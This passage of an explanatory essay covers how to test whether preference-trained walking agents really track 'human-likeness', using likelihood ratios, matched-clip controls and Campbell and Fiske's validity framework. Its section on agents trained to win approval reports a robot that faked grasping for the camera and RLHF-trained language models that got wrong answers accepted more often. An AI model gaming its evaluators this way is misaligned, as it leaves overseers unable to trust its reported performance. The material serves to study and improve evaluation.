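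Steadiness and speed are part of what makes a walk look human, so an agent that changes them is doing some of what the user asked. But if the walker is already upright and moving at a normal pace, the human-likeness setting may have no further effect.

### How much does a correct set count?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second, and observing the result multiplies the odds in favour of the first by this ratio. Suppose evaluators correctly order 90% of the sets from an agent that tracks human-likeness. If an agent ignores the request, they order a set correctly by chance one time in six, so one correct ordering multiplies the odds in favour of tracking by 0.9 ÷ (1/6) = 5.4. Correct orderings of two independent sets multiply the odds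 by 5.4², or about 29.

Another agent might only get steadier as the requested level rises. If people treat steadier behaviour as more human-like, they will order about 90% of its sets correctly, the same as for the tracking agent. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so a correct set does not change the odds that an agent is tracking the request rather than only getting steadier.

The table shows how a researcher's beliefs change, starting at 40% that the agent tracks human-likeness, 40% that it changes only steadiness and 20% that it ignores the request. The last two rows add sets in which all three clips are equally steady. These sets are harder to sort, so the assumed share that evaluators order correctly is only 60% for the agent that tracks human-likeness and one in six for either of the others.

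| Evidence so far | Tracks human-likeness | Changes only steadiness | Ignores the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| One correct ordinary set | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Two correct ordinary sets | 49.6% | 49.6% | 0.9% |
| Two ordinary sets and one matched set | 78% | 22% | 0.4% |
| Two ordinary sets and two matched sets | 93% | 7% | 0.1% |

Adding more correct rankings of ordinary sets would never raise the first column above 50%, but one correct ranking of a matched set raises it to 78%. If evaluators rank a matched set incorrectly, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ (5/6), or 0.48, which roughly halves the odds that the agent tracks human-likeness.

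The starting beliefs and the 90% and 60% are invented, but changing them wouldn't alter the main point. Dong and colleagues' 93% for the walker is very strong evidence that the agent doesn't ignore the request. On its own, it is almost no evidence about whether the request changes human-likeness or only steadiness.

### Controls that separate the explanations

A control is an extra comparison that gives different results under different explanations. Each of the following deals with a particular way in which an agent could earn a correct ranking without tracking human-likeness:

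| What the request may really change | Control | Result that counts against this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steadiness, speed or posture | Match the clips on these measurements | People still give the requested order |
| Speed alone | Ask other people to sort the same clips by speed | Sorting by speed gives the requested order much less often |
| Only whether the walker falls | Add several levels at which it never falls | The order continues among the upright clips |
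| A general impression of smooth, capable movement | Add a real person's slow or uneven walk | People rank the person above a smoother robot |
| Something unrelated to the annotators' answers | Train agents on shuffled answers | Only about one in six of these agents gives the requested order |

Matching is easy in a simulator. A script can measure each clip's average speed, average torso height and amount of torso shake, discard the clips with falls, and build sets of three clips with similar values. However, matching can select unusual clips. If the walker falls in nine of ten recordings at level 0.1, only the tenth can be used in a matched set, and it may be exceptionally human-like for that level. The team should therefore report how many recordings it discarded at each level.

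Yuan and colleagues' agent offers another way to match clips, since it takes a level for each of the five attributes. The researchers could hold speed, stride, leg preference and torso height at 0.5 and change only human-likeness. They have already done the reverse, keeping the requested human-likeness at 1 while changing speed, stride and torso height to demonstrate control over them. They would still need to measure the clips, because an agent told to keep its speed at 0.5 may speed up anyway.

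If people still rank matched clips correctly, the request must change something besides the matched qualities. If they can't, the agent may have changed only steadiness, or matching may have removed much of what makes a walk look human.

To check whether another attribute could explain a correct ranking, a team can ask a second group to sort the same clips by that attribute. Suppose one group sorts 20 sets by human-likeness and gets 18 in the requested order, while another group sorts them by speed. If sorting by speed also puts 18 sets in the order requested for human-likeness, people could have passed the test by looking at speed alone. If it puts only six in that order, speed alone would not have been enough for most of the sets. The team can also try the reverse and ask people to judge human-likeness in clips made at different requested speeds. Dong and colleagues already have clips for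 every attribute, so they could run both checks by changing only the questions.

A person's walk is most informative when it breaks the pattern in the robot's clips. If the most human-like robot clips are also the fastest, the person should walk slowly, because evaluators who judge by speed will then rank the person below a running robot. As before, the team should replay the person's movement on the walker's body.

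Agents trained on shuffled answers learn from the same clips, but each answer about human-likeness comes from a different pair of clips, so the human-likeness setting has no meaning. Clips of these agents' behaviour could still be ranked in the requested order, for example if the policy handled a rare input such as 0.1 badly and made the walker fall. One shuffled agent isn't enough, because it has a one in six chance of matching the order by luck.

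Shuffling the crowd workers' answers can't detect an agent that learned only steadiness, because it removes the information about falls along with everything else. A better comparison is an agent trained on answers from a script that always calls the steadier clip more human-like. If people sort this agent's clips by human-likeness as accurately as the original agent's, there is no sign that the crowd workers' answers taught the original agent anything beyond steadiness.

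### When annotators and evaluators share a definition

Suppose the researchers told both annotators and evaluators that people drag their left leg when they walk. The annotators would prefer clips with a dragging leg, the agent would learn to drag it more at higher levels, and the evaluators would sort the clips perfectly. The result would show that the training worked as intended, but it couldn't show that the definition of human-like walking was right, because nobody in the study had a reason to question it.

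Dong and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this problem by leaving the rule about falling and shaking out of the evaluators' instructions and defining human-likeness only as similarity to human behaviour. Any evaluators who ranked by steadiness chose to do so themselves. But before judging the walker, the evaluators saw three seconds of its earlier movement and the strength model's score for that movement. An evaluator who saw a stiff but steady walk with a human-likeness score of 0.8 would have an example of movement that gets a high score.

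Yuan and colleagues' quality checks may also have narrowed the definition of human-likeness. The researchers wrote the five worked examples themselves, and they discarded labels that agreed too rarely with the experts' answers. This removes careless work when the task is a left turn in traffic, but when the task is human-likeness, it may also remove labels from people who sincerely disagree with the researchers about what a human walk looks like. The remaining labels will be more consistent, but they will partly reflect the researchers' idea of human-likeness.

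Recruiting new evaluators and giving them no definition would help, but they might still share the annotators' assumptions about how robots and people move. Comparing their judgments with evidence from another source, such as recordings of people walking, would be a stronger check.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure a trait such as honesty, which nobody can observe directly. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed two requirements for such measures: different ways of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and a measure shouldn't agree too closely with measures of other traits (discriminant validity).

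They distinguish validity from reliability, which is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible. The walker's annotators and evaluators use very similar methods, since both watch short clips of the same robot and say which shows more of an attribute. Their agreement is therefore closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. If the evaluators' judgements agreed with a comparison to recorded human movement, that would be better evidence of validity, because those two methods are less likely to produce the same errors.

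One of Campbell and Fiske's examples is a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, in which schoolchildren rated one another. Their ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but the courtesy ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The pupils seem to have rated their general impression of each child rather than the separate traits. Edward Thorndike had noticed this "halo effect" by 1920, when he thought a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality was unreasonably high.

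Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. For the walker, suppose a team has people rate 60 clips for human-likeness and for steadiness. A program then computes how close each clip is to recordings of people and how little the torso shakes. The correlations might be:

| | People's ratings of human-likeness | People's ratings of steadiness |
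|---|---|---|
| People's ratings of steadiness | 0.70 | |
| Closeness to human recordings | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Measured steadiness | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The correlations of 0.50 and 0.60 are evidence of convergent validity because each compares two ways of measuring the same quality. They are also higher than the correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 between different qualities measured in different ways, which is evidence of discriminant validity. If the 0.50 and 0.30 were swapped, measured steadiness would predict human-likeness ratings better than measured closeness to real people would, and the team should suspect that evaluators were mostly rating steadiness.

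The 0.70 is still a concern because Campbell and Fiske would ideally want two measures of the same quality to agree more closely (here, 0.50) than one group's ratings of two different qualities (0.70). A halo effect could explain the gap, because people who like a clip may rate it highly on everything. Asking separate groups to rate human-likeness and steadiness would reduce this effect. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures rarely met all of their requirements, so failing this one doesn't make the ratings worthless.

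These correlations test the ratings, but the team still has to show that the request changes how human-like the agent's behaviour is. It can check whether, among equally steady clips, a higher requested level raises both the human-likeness ratings and the closeness to human recordings.

Discriminant evidence is never complete because, as Campbell and Fiske put it, nobody can establish that a trait "is differentiated from all other traits". For example, a team that has separated human-likeness from steadiness and speed hasn't separated it from smoothness or from symmetry between the legs. The team should therefore test the most plausible alternatives and name them when it reports the result.

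Later researchers developed more elaborate statistical versions of this method. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a proposed update for the framework's 65th anniversary, argues that convergence failures and disagreement about the right model have limited the use of those versions. A team with a few dozen clips can learn a lot just by comparing the correlations.

### Agents trained to win approval

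Evaluators may also be wrong because training has made the agent good at producing behaviour that looks right. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was trained to grasp objects using feedback from people who compared videos of its attempts. Instead, the robot held its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

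A second camera angle would have caught this error, but blinding wouldn't have, because evaluators who don't know how a robot was trained still see the same misleading view. A second angle could also help with the three-dimensional humanoid, which might look steady from one side while leaning towards the camera.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval can make people worse at judging a model's answers. They gave language models questions about long passages and programming problems, and compared the answers from before and after this training. For the reading questions, they used one reward based on people's judgments of similar answers and another based on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests, to imitate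 the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each reading answer and gave 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The "wrong answers accepted" columns cover only cases where both versions of the model were wrong.

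| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first row, evaluators ended up being wrong more than half the time. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, and they were also harder to read.

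Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval, or an imitation of it, caused the problem, rather than additional training as such. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses the same problem theoretically and uses the term "deceptive inflation" for performance that looks better than it is.

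There is no evidence that the walkers mislead their evaluators in this way, and TD3BC makes this harder for Yuan and colleagues' walker by penalising departures from the recordings. But both projects collected people's comparisons from existing recordings and didn't ask for more while the agent was learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected new comparisons during training and found that this prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Without such checks, people may not notice a movement that the strength model scores too highly until the final evaluation.

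### When the impression is the target

The grasping robot and the language models failed at tasks with a right answer. People can be wrong about whether the robot is holding the object or whether a program works. Human-likeness, as people judge it, may have no hidden fact of this kind. If a game studio wants a character that players see as human, and they do, the character has fully succeeded.

Christiano and colleagues took a similar position on goals for which nobody can write a reward function. They described the goal in words and asked a person to judge how well the agent's behaviour met it. On this view, it doesn't matter whether evaluators respond to steadiness, rhythm or something they can't name. If steadier clips really look more human to them, an agent that gets steadier has done what the user asked.

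This is a good answer to the objection that evaluators might have the wrong definition, if the evaluators resemble the people the agent is for. Five laboratory colleagues can't represent a game's players. Viewing conditions also matter, because a walk that looks human for four seconds from the side may not when watched for ten minutes from every angle.

It doesn't resolve the objections about spacing and steadiness, because a user still expects a level of 0.6 to look different from 0.1 and the setting to have an effect once the walker stays upright. Matched clips and extra levels are therefore useful even if only the viewer's impression counts.

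Sometimes an agent needs to behave as real people do, not just look human to viewers. Engineers who test a self-driving car with simulated pedestrians, for example, need the pedestrians to step into the road as real people do, even if viewers find that behaviour odd. The engineers need to compare the simulation with measurements of real pedestrians, and a blind ranking can't replace that comparison.

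If the viewer's impression is the target, the annotators' instructions should change as well. Telling annotators to mark down falling and shaking replaces their impression with the researchers' rule. A better instruction would ask only which clip looks more like a person, and the researchers could then check how often annotators chose the steadier clip.
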